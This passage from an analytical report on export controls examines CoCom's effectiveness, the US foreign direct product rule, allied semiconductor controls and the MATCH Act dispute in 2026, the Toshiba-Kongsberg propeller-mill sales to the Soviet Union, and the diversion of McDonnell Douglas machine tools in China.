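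Lind and Mastanduno also cite more favourable judgements. Philip Hanson, who studied the Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded in 1981 that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Lind and Mastanduno themselves think that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the embargo was narrow.

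None of these figures is firm. Mountain was assessing a programme he had run, and the officials who described Soviet theft in the 1980s wanted tighter controls. Mountain's 1978 estimate of two to five years is also far below the 10–12 years that the department later gave for the mid-1970s, though the two estimates may have measured different things.

The evidence that control lists grow over time is mixed. The entry for five-axis machine tools came to cover more civilian trade even though no one extended it, and Wassenaar members eventually narrowed it. Personal computers fit the pessimistic account better. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling models that, according to the *Economist*, anyone could buy "at a thousand different places".

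The evidence that partners defected is much stronger. French companies sold the Soviet Union milling machines that CoCom's rules prohibited. The French government later said in its defence that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been in fashion and that CoCom "did not work very well". Japan's Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests for similar equipment but reconsidered when it learned of the French sales. Those sales removed its main reason to keep refusing, since refusal no longer kept such machines from the Soviet Union.

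Toshiba Machine's earlier refusals in the same episode show that CoCom's control had worked for a time. China's experience also suggests that the controls worked. GAO wrote in 1996 that multilateral controls had made it hard for China to acquire advanced machine tools, and Chinese purchases from Western Europe followed as those controls relaxed. China's economy was also growing quickly in those years, so the end of the veto cannot explain all of the increase in purchases.

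Lind and Mastanduno attribute the Soviet lag mainly to Soviet industry's inability to absorb the technology it obtained. Managers had quotas to meet and little reason to risk a new process. Hanson found that British exporters of a chemical plant had to rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands, three turns and the direction. Poor absorption is a less convincing explanation for machine tools than for chips or chemicals, because a shipyard can make propellers with a milling machine without understanding or copying it. The shipyard needs the machine, the controller, the software and some training, all of which the seller can supply. Poor absorption therefore gave the West little protection once a machine had arrived, and the West had to rely mostly on suppliers refusing to sell.

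Until the 1970s, CoCom had some success in delaying Soviet purchases of machine tools, but it had much less after that. Nobody knows how long the delay was, because the French sales came before the better-known Japanese and Norwegian ones, and some Soviet purchases may never have come to light.

### The foreign direct product rule

When persuasion failed, the United States could try to control its partners' exports itself, mainly through two legal rules. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product falls under American export law if more than a set share of its value, usually 25 per cent, consists of controlled American parts. The foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959, covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts.

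Under the rule, a Taiwanese chipmaker needs an American licence for a chip if its factory used American design software or production machines of the kinds the rule specifies, and the buyer or destination is one the rule names. Nearly every chip meets the first condition. Emily Kilcrease, an export control specialist whom Lind and Mastanduno quote, says that "virtually no chip" can be made anywhere without some American equipment or design software.

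The United States has extended both rules since 2022. In October 2023 it reduced the *de minimis* share to zero for some advanced lithography equipment. In December 2024 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. A machine built abroad could then fall under American jurisdiction if it contained a single chip made with American technology. Most modern industrial machines contain such chips, so the rule could have covered almost the whole industry, but it exempted equipment exported from countries with comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. South Korea and Taiwan did not get this exemption.

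The United States had no such power over machine tools. In 2007 it accounted for about 4 per cent of world exports in the relevant categories, and the leading makers of numerical controllers were Fanuc in Japan and Siemens in Germany. The United States had little legal basis for blocking the export of a German mill with a German controller, so it had to persuade the German government to do so.

The United States tried to force its allies to comply with its sanctions in another industry, with poor results. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, some of them with equipment made under American patents. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister and usually a close ally of Ronald Reagan, said "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." European governments told their companies to ignore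 the embargo and fulfil their contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982.

Companies can also escape the rule by removing American technology from their products. Lind and Mastanduno report that American restrictions on satellites encouraged foreign makers to do this, and that the American share of the world satellite market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005. Chipmaking equipment is harder to redesign because some of its American components have few substitutes, but a manufacturer that expects the rule to last for decades has reason to start looking for alternatives.

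### Allied chip controls in late 2026

Five governments matter most to the chip controls. American, Dutch and Japanese companies make the chipmaking machines that are hardest to replace. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the leading AI chips, and South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the high-bandwidth memory used in them. The five have no joint body like CoCom. The United States negotiates with each of the others separately, usually after announcing its own rules.

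The delay has helped Chinese buyers. The United States imposed its restrictions in October 2022, months before matching Dutch and Japanese ones took effect in 2023. In the meantime, Chinese companies stockpiled older deep ultraviolet lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the lithography market. Such machines helped SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, produce the 7-nanometre chips in Huawei phones. Under CoCom, by contrast, a change to the list applied to all members at once.

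The partners also control different things. Japan has avoided naming China in its rules and resisted an American request to restrict chemicals, which are a large Japanese export. South Korea had adopted no matching controls by 2025, although its companies had cut sales of advanced chips to China in order to comply with American law. The United States gave TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix waivers to keep equipping their factories in China, though not for the most advanced production. Lind and Mastanduno compare these waivers to CoCom's exceptions, which also served to keep the partners cooperating.

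The supplier countries differ most on servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, but the Netherlands' ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* These machines need regular servicing, so a ban would affect equipment that China already owns. Early in its term, the second Trump administration asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to stop their companies from servicing it.

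In April 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Its sponsors complain that American controls are stricter than allied ones, so allied companies sell China tools that American companies may not (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). US agencies would have 60 days to identify the equipment and factories that the controls should cover, and the Commerce Department would have 150 days to negotiate matching controls, chiefly with the Netherlands and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. If the talks failed, the department would have to apply the American controls to those countries' equipment. The bill includes a national security waiver for cases that need more time.

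The Dutch government has cooperated on other matters. In June 2026 its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led pact on chip and AI supply chains, in the same week that the government lobbied against the bill in Washington (Gore-Langton 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). By November the dispute had become much sharper, and Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

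The Dutch now want the bill taken out of the annual US defence act. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026) that Sjoerdsma called this the government's main priority and planned to raise the bill with other EU trade ministers. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, took up the Dutch complaint at the ministers' meeting on 30 November, according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026). Three days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China that committee members want in the defence act, Political Wire reported in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

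As of early December 2026, the partners agree that China should not have the most advanced lithography machines, and the Netherlands has never licensed ASML's extreme ultraviolet models for sale there. They disagree about older machines, servicing, and whether the United States may decide for them.

### Whether fewer suppliers make agreement easier

The chip coalition has far fewer members than a machine-tool coalition would have needed. The table lists the ten largest exporters in 2007 of the machine-tool categories that include five-axis mills and grinders, from trade data that Watts and colleagues collected. These categories also include many simpler machines, so the shares are only a rough guide to the five-axis market.

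| Exporter | Exports in 2007 ($ million) | Share of world exports | In Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4,382 | 26% | Yes |
| Japan | 3,846 | 22% | Yes |
| Taiwan | 1,545 | 9% | No |
| Italy | 1,516 | 9% | Yes |
| Switzerland | 877 | 5% | Yes |
| United States | 740 | 4% | Yes |
| South Korea | 478 | 3% | Yes |
| Czech Republic | 438 | 3% | Yes |
| Spain | 405 | 2% | Yes |
| China | 400 | 2% | No |

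Ten countries supplied about 85 per cent of the exports, and two of them, Taiwan and China, were outside Wassenaar. Even a firm agreement between Germany, Japan and the United States would have left nearly half of the trade uncontrolled. In advanced lithography, by contrast, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, and the older types come mainly from ASML and two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon.

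This concentration makes a refusal more effective. It also removes the excuse that France's sales gave Toshiba Machine, because the Dutch cannot say that somebody else would sell China an extreme ultraviolet machine. But American and Japanese companies compete in etching and deposition, the steps that carve and add layers of material on a chip, and the temptation to fill an order that a rival has refused is much the same there as it was for milling machines.

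Concentrated supply does not make a government more willing to refuse exports, however, because all the lost sales fall on one or two companies. ASML is the most valuable listed company in the Netherlands, and China accounted for nearly half of its system sales in early 2024. CoCom's members gave up much less, since trade with the Soviet bloc was never more than 10 per cent of their total trade. They also had Soviet forces close by. The Netherlands faces no direct military threat from China, while South Korea and Taiwan, which are much closer, worry about provoking it. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals that all these countries' industries depend on. A coalition of five may therefore be harder to hold together than CoCom's seventeen, and losing a member does more damage because no other supplier can replace it.

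Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein have proposed a new multilateral regime, called "CoCom's daughter", to coordinate controls on Russia, China and other authoritarian states. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it. They expect that a formal body would force countries such as South Korea to choose openly between the United States and China, and that some would decline to join. The machine-tool record gives some support to each side. Common rules would help reduce the time Chinese buyers have to stockpile, and the sales to China after 1994 show the risk of members losing their veto over each other's exports. But CoCom's own rules weakened in the 1970s, when the United States, its leading member, began asking for exceptions, and the United States has again loosened controls that it wants others to keep. In August 2025 it allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip-design software, reportedly in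 return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. It has since approved far larger exports of AI chips to Chinese companies, while Congress considers whether to make the Dutch stop repairing machines in Chinese factories.

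## The Toshiba-Kongsberg sales to the Soviet Union

The best-documented breach of CoCom's rules began in the autumn of 1979, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet foreign trade organisation, asked the Moscow office of Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, to find makers of computer-controlled milling machines. According to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (Wicken 1988), Wako Koeki approached Toshiba Machine, a leading Japanese toolmaker in which the electronics company Toshiba held a small majority. Toshiba Machine sent a manager to Moscow to negotiate, and in 1981 the company agreed to supply four MBP-110 propeller mills for about $17.4 million.

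Each machine stood two storeys high, weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. It moved nine axes at once. The Tokyo District Court's judgment in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) explains that the machine combined two five-axis units that shared one axis. CoCom members needed special permission to sell the Soviet Union any controller that could move more than two axes at once.

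*The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), a legal study of the case, describes the two propeller sounds that give a submarine away. One is cavitation, the noise of bubbles forming and collapsing around fast-moving blades. The other is a regular tone made as the blades cut through the disturbed water behind the hull. Accurately cut blades of the right shape reduce both sounds. The Soviet navy had a particular reason to want such blades because John Walker, an American naval warrant officer who spied for Moscow for 17 years, had revealed how well the United States could track its submarines.

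### Two false descriptions

Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn the attention of Japanese export officials, so Toshiba Machine sold through its usual agent, C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses. The Soviet buyers insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, and that both manufacturers supply better equipment than the rules allowed. Kongsberg signed its own contract, worth about $2 million, on 24 April 1981. It also provided software for designing and producing propellers.

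Each company then gave its government a false description of the goods. Toshiba Machine told the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which licensed Japanese exports, that it was selling a two-axis machine, the TDP 70/110, to an electric power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg said it was supplying a two-axis version of the NC-2000, a controller it had designed for the communist market, but it had built a nine-axis version under the same name.

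Toshiba Machine also altered the equipment to match its paperwork by fitting two-axis controllers for the export, and MITI certified that the machines fell outside the controls. The machines arrived at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and the first half of 1984, and engineers then converted them there with Kongsberg's help.

The sales involved much more than one shipment. Japanese and Norwegian engineers went to the Soviet Union six times over 18 months to install the machines, according to Wrubel, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check them. When the buyers complained about the machines' performance, Toshiba Machine sent 12 cutter heads and revised software in the summer of 1984. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also lists a second sale, in April 1983, of four five-axis propeller mills for $10.7 million, which the company disguised as drilling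 machines. Western intelligence agencies apparently did not notice any of this until 1985.

Customs officers in Norway and Japan could not check what was in the crates, so the controls depended on the companies' own paperwork. The Tokyo court found that MITI officials normally assumed that "truth is written in all the application forms" and trusted a big trading company, so C. Itoh's reputation helped to hide the sale. American investigators were used to smuggling by small firms that sent goods through third countries. Between 1982 and the mid-1980s they uncovered 2,851 attempted illegal exports worth $177 million, or about $62,000 each. Toshiba Machine's contract was worth about 280 times that average, and the machines went openly to the Soviet Union.

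In Norway the checks were even weaker. In August 1977 Kongsberg gave the trade ministry a list of its products, with a note saying that the embargo did not cover the NC-2000. Later applications referred to the list without saying how many axes each unit could control. The ministry got its technical information about a sale from Bernard Green, who signed the applications and was also head of sales to the communist countries.

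Both companies needed the business. Toshiba Machine had turned to the Soviet Union and Romania after the 1973 oil crisis reduced demand elsewhere, and by 1976 it had a special programme for the two countries. Kongsberg's data division had rarely made a profit and was close to collapse in the early 1980s. It specialised in controllers for complicated machines, the kind CoCom prohibited, and competed with much larger companies in simpler ones. Many of its engineers also saw the embargo as a way for the United States to protect its own industry. Wicken thinks this made the rules easier to break, though he doesn't claim to know what each person was thinking.

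### The insider and the denials

Kumagai, Wako Koeki's Moscow representative, took part in the sale and eventually exposed it after losing his job. According to Japanese officials, he threatened to reveal the sale unless somebody paid him to stay silent, and when nobody did, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Pentagon officials said instead that they had discovered the sale from a series of clues.

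Both accounts may be partly true. *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a retrospective by a CIA analyst who worked on the affair, dates the first intelligence about the machines to early or mid-1986, just after Kumagai's letter. Even by early 1986, more than four and a half years had passed since the contract, and all four machines had been in Leningrad for at least 18 months.

American officials took their intelligence to Tokyo in 1986, and the Japanese government denied the allegations. In December Fred Iklé, an under secretary of defence, returned with more complete evidence. The Japanese government rejected that too, relying on information from Toshiba, the company accused of falsely describing its exports. The participants in the sale had agreed to destroy their documents and submit a false report to MITI.

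The United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris in January 1987. Norway ordered a police investigation the next month. Japan denied the charges again and did not reopen its inquiry until April. Japanese police searched 14 Toshiba Machine offices and homes on 30 April, and Japan then admitted the breach. Prime Minister Yasuhiro Nakasone told parliament that the sales were "a grave act of betrayal", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Japan's High-Technology Sales to Soviets a Betrayal*.

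Toshiba hired an American law firm to investigate its subsidiary. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the firm concluded Toshiba Machine's highest managers had authorised the sale. Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise* adds that the firm's report described burned records and whistleblowers the company had silenced. So some Toshiba Machine employees had objected before Kumagai wrote his letter, but they had no safe place to do so.

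### What the Norwegian police found

The Norwegian police investigated much more than the four Toshiba machines. They examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, and in October 1987 they reported that the sales of 112 of them had broken CoCom's rules. Most of these controllers had gone first to machine makers in other Western countries, which fitted them to their own equipment and exported the result, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. Wicken mentions machine makers in France, Italy, West Germany, Sweden and Japan. Staff of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked all of these governments except Sweden's, along with the British government, to investigate. The Norwegian police also passed on information suggesting that American companies had supplied prohibited technology.

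The total of 112 exaggerates the problem, as Wicken's breakdown shows.

| Controllers sold to the Soviet Union | Number | Status under CoCom's rules |
|---|---|---|
| CNC300 units, mostly for five-axis French machines, 1974–76 | 32 | Members disagreed about whether the rules applied |
| NC-2000, two axes | 29 | Allowed |
| NC-2000, three axes | 55 | Allowed with a licence, for which Kongsberg did not apply |
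| NC-2000, four axes | 7 | Prohibited, though witnesses said they ran three-axis machines |
| More advanced units | 17 | Prohibited |

These categories add up to one less than the police total. The figure of 112 is the police total minus the 29 two-axis units, so it apparently includes the 32 early ones, for which the police did not blame Kongsberg. It also includes 55 units of a kind that Western governments commonly licensed. Wicken thinks only the last 17 improved Soviet manufacturing beyond what CoCom would have accepted. Three went to a maker of nuclear power equipment in Volgodonsk, ten ran five-axis machines from the French company Forest-Line, and four ran the Toshiba machines.

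Most of the 32 early units controlled French mills that cut ship propellers, turbine blades and models of propellers, and some went to the Baltic shipyard, which later received the Toshiba machines. When the sales came up at CoCom in 1976, France said it had not submitted them because it did not think the embargo covered them. Toshiba's investigation also pointed to the French sales, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The finding suited the company, but the Norwegian police evidence supports it.

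### How much the machines helped Soviet submarines

American estimates of the damage were large. One Pentagon official said the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25–30 billion on anti-submarine warfare over the next 15 to 20 years to make up for it. Another estimate put the cost of modifying detection equipment at more than $10 billion. Senator Jesse Helms said the distance at which NATO specialists could hear a Soviet submarine had fallen from 200 miles to 10. Figures collected by King's College London range from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody had a reliable way to calculate the loss.

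Attributing the whole cost to the machines makes sense only if they caused most of the quieting. Soviet submarines had been getting quieter for a long time. Norwegian defence researchers estimated that their noise had halved every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate it would fall to a twentieth in about 13 years, and some American politicians attributed a reduction of that size to the machines alone. The politicians' one piece of evidence for a sudden change was that American submarines had followed a noisy Soviet boat to its port and found it much quieter when it came out.

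The timing also counts against a large effect. Only two of the Toshiba machines were in place by December 1983. By then the Soviet navy had introduced three new classes of submarine, the Oscar in 1981, the Kilo in 1982 and the Typhoon in 1983, and Western observers counted the Oscar and Typhoon among the quieter new types. Their original propellers could hardly have been made on machines that were still in Japan. The Sierra class of 1984 and the Akula class of 1985 could more plausibly have benefited. American officials contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Vice Admiral Bruce DeMars, who oversaw submarine warfare on the US Navy staff, called the Soviet gains "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

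Wicken concludes from Norwegian military assessments that most of a nuclear submarine's detectable noise came from its machinery, not its propeller, and the Soviet Union had also improved its engines and hulls. But as a submarine's machinery gets quieter, its propeller accounts for more of the remaining noise, so the imported machine tools could still have helped.

American leaders also disagreed about how much espionage had contributed to the quieting of Soviet submarines. John Lehman, the navy secretary, said in 1987 that the Walker spy ring was "in no small measure" responsible, while Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, blamed the machine tools. The explanations are compatible, since Walker's information gave the Soviet navy a reason to make its submarines quieter and the machines gave it one way to do so.

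The machines probably helped the Soviet Union most by speeding up propeller production. Norwegian and American experts agreed that the Soviet Union already knew how to design quiet propellers and could finish them by hand. American yards also did much of the finishing by hand, after computer-controlled mills had removed excess metal from the casting. But hand finishing was slow, and the Soviet fleet had about 300 submarines. With the new machines, the shipyard could replace noisy propellers much sooner. Melvyn Paisley, an assistant secretary of the US Navy, thought that most Soviet advances in submarines were home-grown, but he named production technology as one of two areas in which stolen or purchased Western knowledge had mattered.

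The evidence therefore indicates that the sales did serious damage, probably by giving the Soviet Union several years' advantage in producing one important component, but it does not justify attributing the whole $25–30 billion to the machines.

Many of the people who gave figures had other interests in the case. The CIA analyst writes that many Defense Department officials used and leaked the agency's information to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and anti-submarine technology. Wicken adds that the Pentagon's technology security office publicised the affair while it was fighting congressional attempts to loosen American export controls. The Japanese government and Toshiba had equally good reasons to play down the damage. The Tokyo court found no proof that the sale had interfered with international peace and security, but it was deciding a criminal case and did not need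 to settle how loud Soviet submarines were.

### Fines, lost trade and American sanctions

In March 1988 the court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $15,700. The Soviet Union had paid more than 4 billion yen for the four machines, so the fine was about 0.05 per cent of the price. The court also sentenced two managers to ten months and one year in prison but suspended both terms for three years. It noted that they had followed their superiors' instructions and had not sought personal profit.

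Neither man faced charges over the machines, because Japan's three-year time limit for prosecution had expired. The case covered only the cutter heads and software that the company had sent in the summer of 1984, which were worth about 24 million yen. The cutter heads left Yokohama on 20 June 1984, and police arrested two managers on 26 May 1987, less than four weeks before the time limit would have expired for that shipment too.

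Norwegian prosecutors had even less time. The statute of limitations for export control offences was two years, and Norwegian officials said it ran out on 4 June 1987, about five months after they learned of the case. Breaking CoCom's rules was not in itself a crime in Norway, so the police could charge Green only with giving false information to the ministry. By October they had charged two more people.

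Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 communist countries for a year. King's College London estimates that the ban cost the company over $100 million in business, more than 6,000 times the fine. C. Itoh could not export machine tools to those countries for three months. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, followed by the chairman and president of Toshiba itself. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and ended Kongsberg's own business with the Soviet bloc.

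Many members of the US Congress thought this was too little. In June 1987 the Senate approved an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would have banned imports from Toshiba, Kongsberg and all their subsidiaries for two to five years. Toshiba employed about 4,000 people in the United States, and American companies that depended on its parts, including Apple, which used them in its printers, lobbied against the ban.

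The Reagan administration also opposed the ban. The State Department argued in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) that punishing allied companies would make their governments less willing to cooperate, and that fixed standards would show exporters how to avoid sanctions. Wrubel agreed that Japan and Norway should act first, because the sale had involved no American goods and nobody had shown that Toshiba knew what its subsidiary was doing.

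The claim that Toshiba had known nothing soon became harder to defend. In August 1987 the CIA told the administration that it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba itself had been transferring microelectronics technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied any wrongdoing. Colin Powell was reportedly unconvinced after a briefing, and officials pressed the agency to revise its assessment, but it refused. Members of Congress received the same briefings and used them against the administration. A Defense Department official argued that the CIA should publish only what it could prove in court, which would have kept it from reporting most diversions.

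Congress passed the sanctions in August 1988 as part of the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act, but in a weaker form than the Senate had proposed. For three years the United States banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company. Their parent companies lost only the right to sell to the US government, with some exceptions, so Toshiba could keep selling televisions and computers to American consumers.

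### The reforms in Japan and Norway

Both governments changed their systems before the American sanctions became law. On 30 June 1987, the day the Senate voted on the Garn amendment, MITI announced that it would employ more inspectors and outside technical specialists. Its inspectors could also request reports from companies other than the exporter. This change best addressed what had gone wrong, because an official with doubts about a Japanese machine could now question others involved in the sale. By 10 July the ministry had 63 examiners in its security export control office.

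In September the Japanese parliament raised the maximum prison term for illegal exports from three years to five, which also extended the time limit for prosecution to five years. The government could now suspend a company's exports for up to three years. Toshiba announced an internal compliance programme, which American officials called the first in Japan for strategic exports.

Norway proposed a ten-year time limit for prosecution and a maximum of five years in prison. The new law would also cover services, technology and exports through third countries, and would make negligence an offence. The government planned to carry out random checks of companies' export procedures and to add five to ten specialists to the customs service and four licensing officers. By one American count, the whole licensing system had employed only six people.

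The threat of American sanctions probably hastened these reforms, since Japan had done little in response to private warnings, but the sanctions themselves came too late to have caused them. This gives some support to both sides of the argument in Washington. The State Department could point to allied cooperation, and Congress could reply that it began only after lawmakers became angry.

In 1988, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported much tighter enforcement, "at least for now". A list of cases published by the National Academies shows that Japan continued to prosecute. In 1989 a Tokyo court fined Prometron Techniques 5 million yen, two and a half times Toshiba Machine's fine. Japanese authorities also punished someone who had only planned to send personal computers and integrated circuits to North Korea. These sources cannot show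 how many illegal sales went undetected, but companies now had more reason to think that the government might act.

The new institutions lasted longer than the newspaper expected. Japanese industry and government set up CISTEC to advise exporters on the controls, and it was still operating in 2012, when WorldECR's *CISTEC* described it as a model of cooperation. In Norway, responsibility for export controls later moved to the foreign ministry, which worked with the customs and police security services (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021). Norway now has a separate Directorate for Export Control and Sanctions, according to the Norwegian government's *Exports of defence related products in 2024*.

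Japanese courts did not always use the heavier penalties. *Company President Fined over Unauthorized Pump Export* describes a later case in which a company and its president were fined 1 million yen each after the company sold China a pump that could be used to make lethal chemicals. Licensing officers in both countries still had to rely on exporters to say what they were selling, which is one reason Japanese toolmakers later built locking devices into their machines.

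## Licence conditions and checks on approved buyers

Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg got their equipment to Leningrad by lying about what it was. In other cases, officials knew what the machines could do and licensed the sale, but later regretted it or lost track of the machines.

In 1972 the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder, of Springfield, Vermont, sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for grinding the ball grooves in miniature bearings. American officials had blocked a Soviet order for 45 of them about a decade earlier, after objections from the Pentagon and the Senate. Supporters of the 1972 sale argued that European and Japanese companies made similar grinders. Critics later blamed the sale for the accuracy of the SS-18 and other Soviet missiles, whose guidance gyroscopes needed good bearings. But flight tests of the SS-18 were under way in 1973, before the new grinders could have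 contributed much. More accurate versions followed late in the decade and may have benefited. However, a missile programme needs few bearings, and Soviet engineers could have picked the best from a large ordinary batch, so the grinders may have saved labour more than they added accuracy.

Matrix Churchill, a toolmaker in Coventry, England, came under Iraqi ownership in 1987 and sold Iraq computer-controlled lathes. British ministers licensed the exports for general engineering, although intelligence reports had indicated by late 1987 that the lathes were going to munitions factories. Officials let early shipments proceed partly to protect the source of those reports. When customs prosecuted three of the company's directors in 1992, the trial collapsed after Alan Clark, a former trade minister, conceded that he had been "economical with the actualité" about the machines' use. Paul Henderson,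 one of the directors, had been passing information to British intelligence. The government therefore had good information about where the lathes went, but its licences described a use that ministers had reason to doubt.

### Machines for a factory that did not exist

American officials took more precautions with a 1994 sale to China. GAO later reconstructed the case from files and interviews. The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing a plant in Columbus, Ohio, where it had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. It sold surplus machines for about $5 million to the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), which bought for both China's military and its civil aviation industry. The two companies also had a deal worth about $1 billion to build 40 airliners in China under the Trunkliner programme. CATIC had warned in 1993 that the outcome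 of the machine purchase would have "a big influence" on that programme.

Nineteen of the machines needed individual licences: ten five-axis machines, six simpler mills, two machines for measuring finished parts, and a hydraulic press that stretches sheet metal over a mould. The stated user was the CATIC Machining Center, a factory in Beijing that CATIC had not begun to build. McDonnell Douglas told officials that construction would start in October 1994 and production 14 months later. The Commerce Department skipped its usual check of the buyer's premises because the factory did not exist yet. Its officials said they had licensed machine tools for unbuilt factories before, since large machines are easier to install while a building is going up, but they could not readily give GAO an example.

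The Navy, the Air Force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Intelligence Agency objected at first. The intelligence agency judged that the machines had more capacity than 40 airliners required, which left some spare for military work. In July 1994 the press reported that China would build only 20 of the aircraft. In August McDonnell Douglas assured the Defense Department that it had a firm contract for 40, although in May it had agreed in principle with CATIC to change that contract. Informants had also supplied a list of the Ohio machines, reportedly recovered from the rubbish of a CATIC subsidiary in California. An aircraft factory in Shenyang had circled the items it wanted on the list.

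The Commerce Department thought the risk was low because the machines were between 9 and 26 years old, foreign companies sold similar or better ones, and McDonnell Douglas employees would work at the new centre for at least four years. The company pressed for a quick decision, saying that the Air Force wanted it out of the Ohio plant by 5 July and that storage was costing $45,000 a month. Air Force officials said the company had chosen the date itself, and the Air Force later charged about $7,500 a month. The machines' age was also less reassuring than it seemed, because machine tools last for decades and new electronics and software can modernise an old one.

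The objecting agencies eventually agreed to approve the sale with conditions. Several defence officials told GAO that this was their best option, since the senior interagency committee would probably have approved the licences anyway. On 13 September 1994 the US embassy in Beijing obtained CATIC's written assurance about the use of the machines. Embassy officials reported the assurance in a cable, adding that CATIC had not decided where to put the centre and might choose an aircraft factory in another city. The Defense Department said that it never received the cable. The Commerce Department issued the licences on 14 September.

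### How the fourteen conditions worked

Officials copied many of the 14 conditions from earlier licences and wrote others for this sale. CATIC could run only programs for Trunkliner parts and other agreed McDonnell Douglas work, and passwords would control who could use them. A meter on each machine would record its running hours, which staff would copy into a logbook every day. McDonnell Douglas had to inspect the machines and report every quarter for two years. CATIC could not move or resell the machines or put them to military use, and it had to store them all in one place until the centre was ready.

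Some officials doubted the value of these measures while still discussing them. A meter records how long a machine has run but not what it has made. A McDonnell Douglas engineer could recognise a part that did not belong to a Trunkliner, but might be unable to tell whether it was for a fighter or another civilian product.

Fifteen machines reached China between November 1994 and February 1995. When McDonnell Douglas employees took an inventory on 24 March, they found nine of them in crates at two sites in Tianjin, a port two hours' drive from Beijing. The other six were the stretch press, a five-axis machine, three three-axis mills and a measuring machine. CATIC had sent them to the Nanchang Aircraft Company, more than 800 miles south of Beijing. The company made fighters, cruise missiles and motorcycles and had no part in the Trunkliner programme.

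The employees had seen the crates in Tianjin, but for Nanchang they relied on a letter in which CATIC said the machines were still packed. When two company representatives went there in August, they found the press in a new building with no doorway big enough for it, so workers must have put up the walls around it. There were trenches for power cables but no electricity. A Nanchang vice-president apologised and said the factory had expected no trouble getting permission for a second-hand press.

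| Condition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Install the machines at the Beijing centre and store them together until then | CATIC abandoned its plan for the centre and sent the machines to three sites |
| Written assurance from CATIC about the user and the use | CATIC broke it, but a senior Commerce official said that it gave the government leverage to have the machines moved |
| Quarterly inspection by McDonnell Douglas | The company found the diversion at its first inventory and reported it 11 days later |
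| Hour meters, passwords and approved programs | Untested, because no machine had run by the time GAO reported |
| Visit by a US official after installation | Chinese objections kept embassy staff out of Nanchang, and an official saw crates in Shanghai a year later |
| Notice of changes to the Trunkliner contract | The partners halved Chinese production seven weeks after the licences, and officials could count the spare capacity only against future applications |

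The condition that worked depended on the exporter, which had mixed interests. McDonnell Douglas reported the diversion promptly, but in August 1995 it applied to leave the six machines in Nanchang, where they would make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. The Commerce Department refused permission for five of them. It returned the application for the sixth, a press, without a decision, which officials later called a mistake.

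The government responded more slowly than the company. The Commerce Department took six weeks to order the machines back to a single storage site and to suspend the licences for four large five-axis machines that were still in the United States. In September 1995 a Commerce official told other agencies that the enforcement office was looking into the matter, but the office did not open an investigation until 7 November, after the Defense Department requested one in writing. A senior official explained that the licensing staff could already correct the problem by suspending or amending the licences.

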